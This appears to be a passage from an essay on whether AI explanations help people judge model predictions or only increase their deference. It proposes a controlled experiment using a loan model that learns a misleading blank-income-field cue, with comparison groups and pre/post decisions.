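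This objection has some force against the experiments on incomes, pupils and loans, where participants had only a table of facts about a stranger. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rejected a language model's answer usually didn't have a better one. The objection is weaker for clinicians trained to read X-rays, and weaker still for people who were given a passage containing the correct answer.

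A lack of knowledge can explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why people dropped correct answers more often when they had explanations. In the loan experiment, participants had reached those answers by themselves from the same table of facts. The explanations seem to have made them more willing to defer to the model in general, which is a problem even if they also learned something about how it works.

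### What a fair test would need

The narratives should come from evidence about the model that makes the predictions, and someone should check them against that evidence. One group should get the same evidence as a plain list, and another should get only the prediction, to separate the effect of the narrative from that of the evidence. A further group should get a narrative about a different case, as in *Quality Without Usefulness*, to measure how much people defer to any fluent text.

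The evidence must also be able to reveal a mistake, and readers need enough knowledge to recognise it. For example, researchers could train a loan model on records in which customers who leave the income field blank are usually wealthy, so that it learns to treat a blank field as a good sign. They could then test it on applicants who left the field blank because they had no income. Experienced loan officers who read that the blank field counted strongly in an applicant's favour would have a good reason to overrule the model.

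Other cases should involve mistakes that no explanation could reveal, such as when an applicant lost her job after taking out the loan. If the narrative helps people understand the model, they should overrule the model more often when it relies on a blank field, but not in these other cases. If they change how often they follow the model in both kinds of case, the narrative has probably only changed how much they trust the model.

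Participants should decide before seeing the model's prediction and again afterwards. After reading the explanation but before making their final decision, they should also predict what the model would do if the income field were filled in. Researchers could then distinguish people who misunderstood the model from people who understood it but followed it anyway.

Finally, the experiment needs enough participants and enough wrong predictions to measure reliance on the wrong predictions alone.
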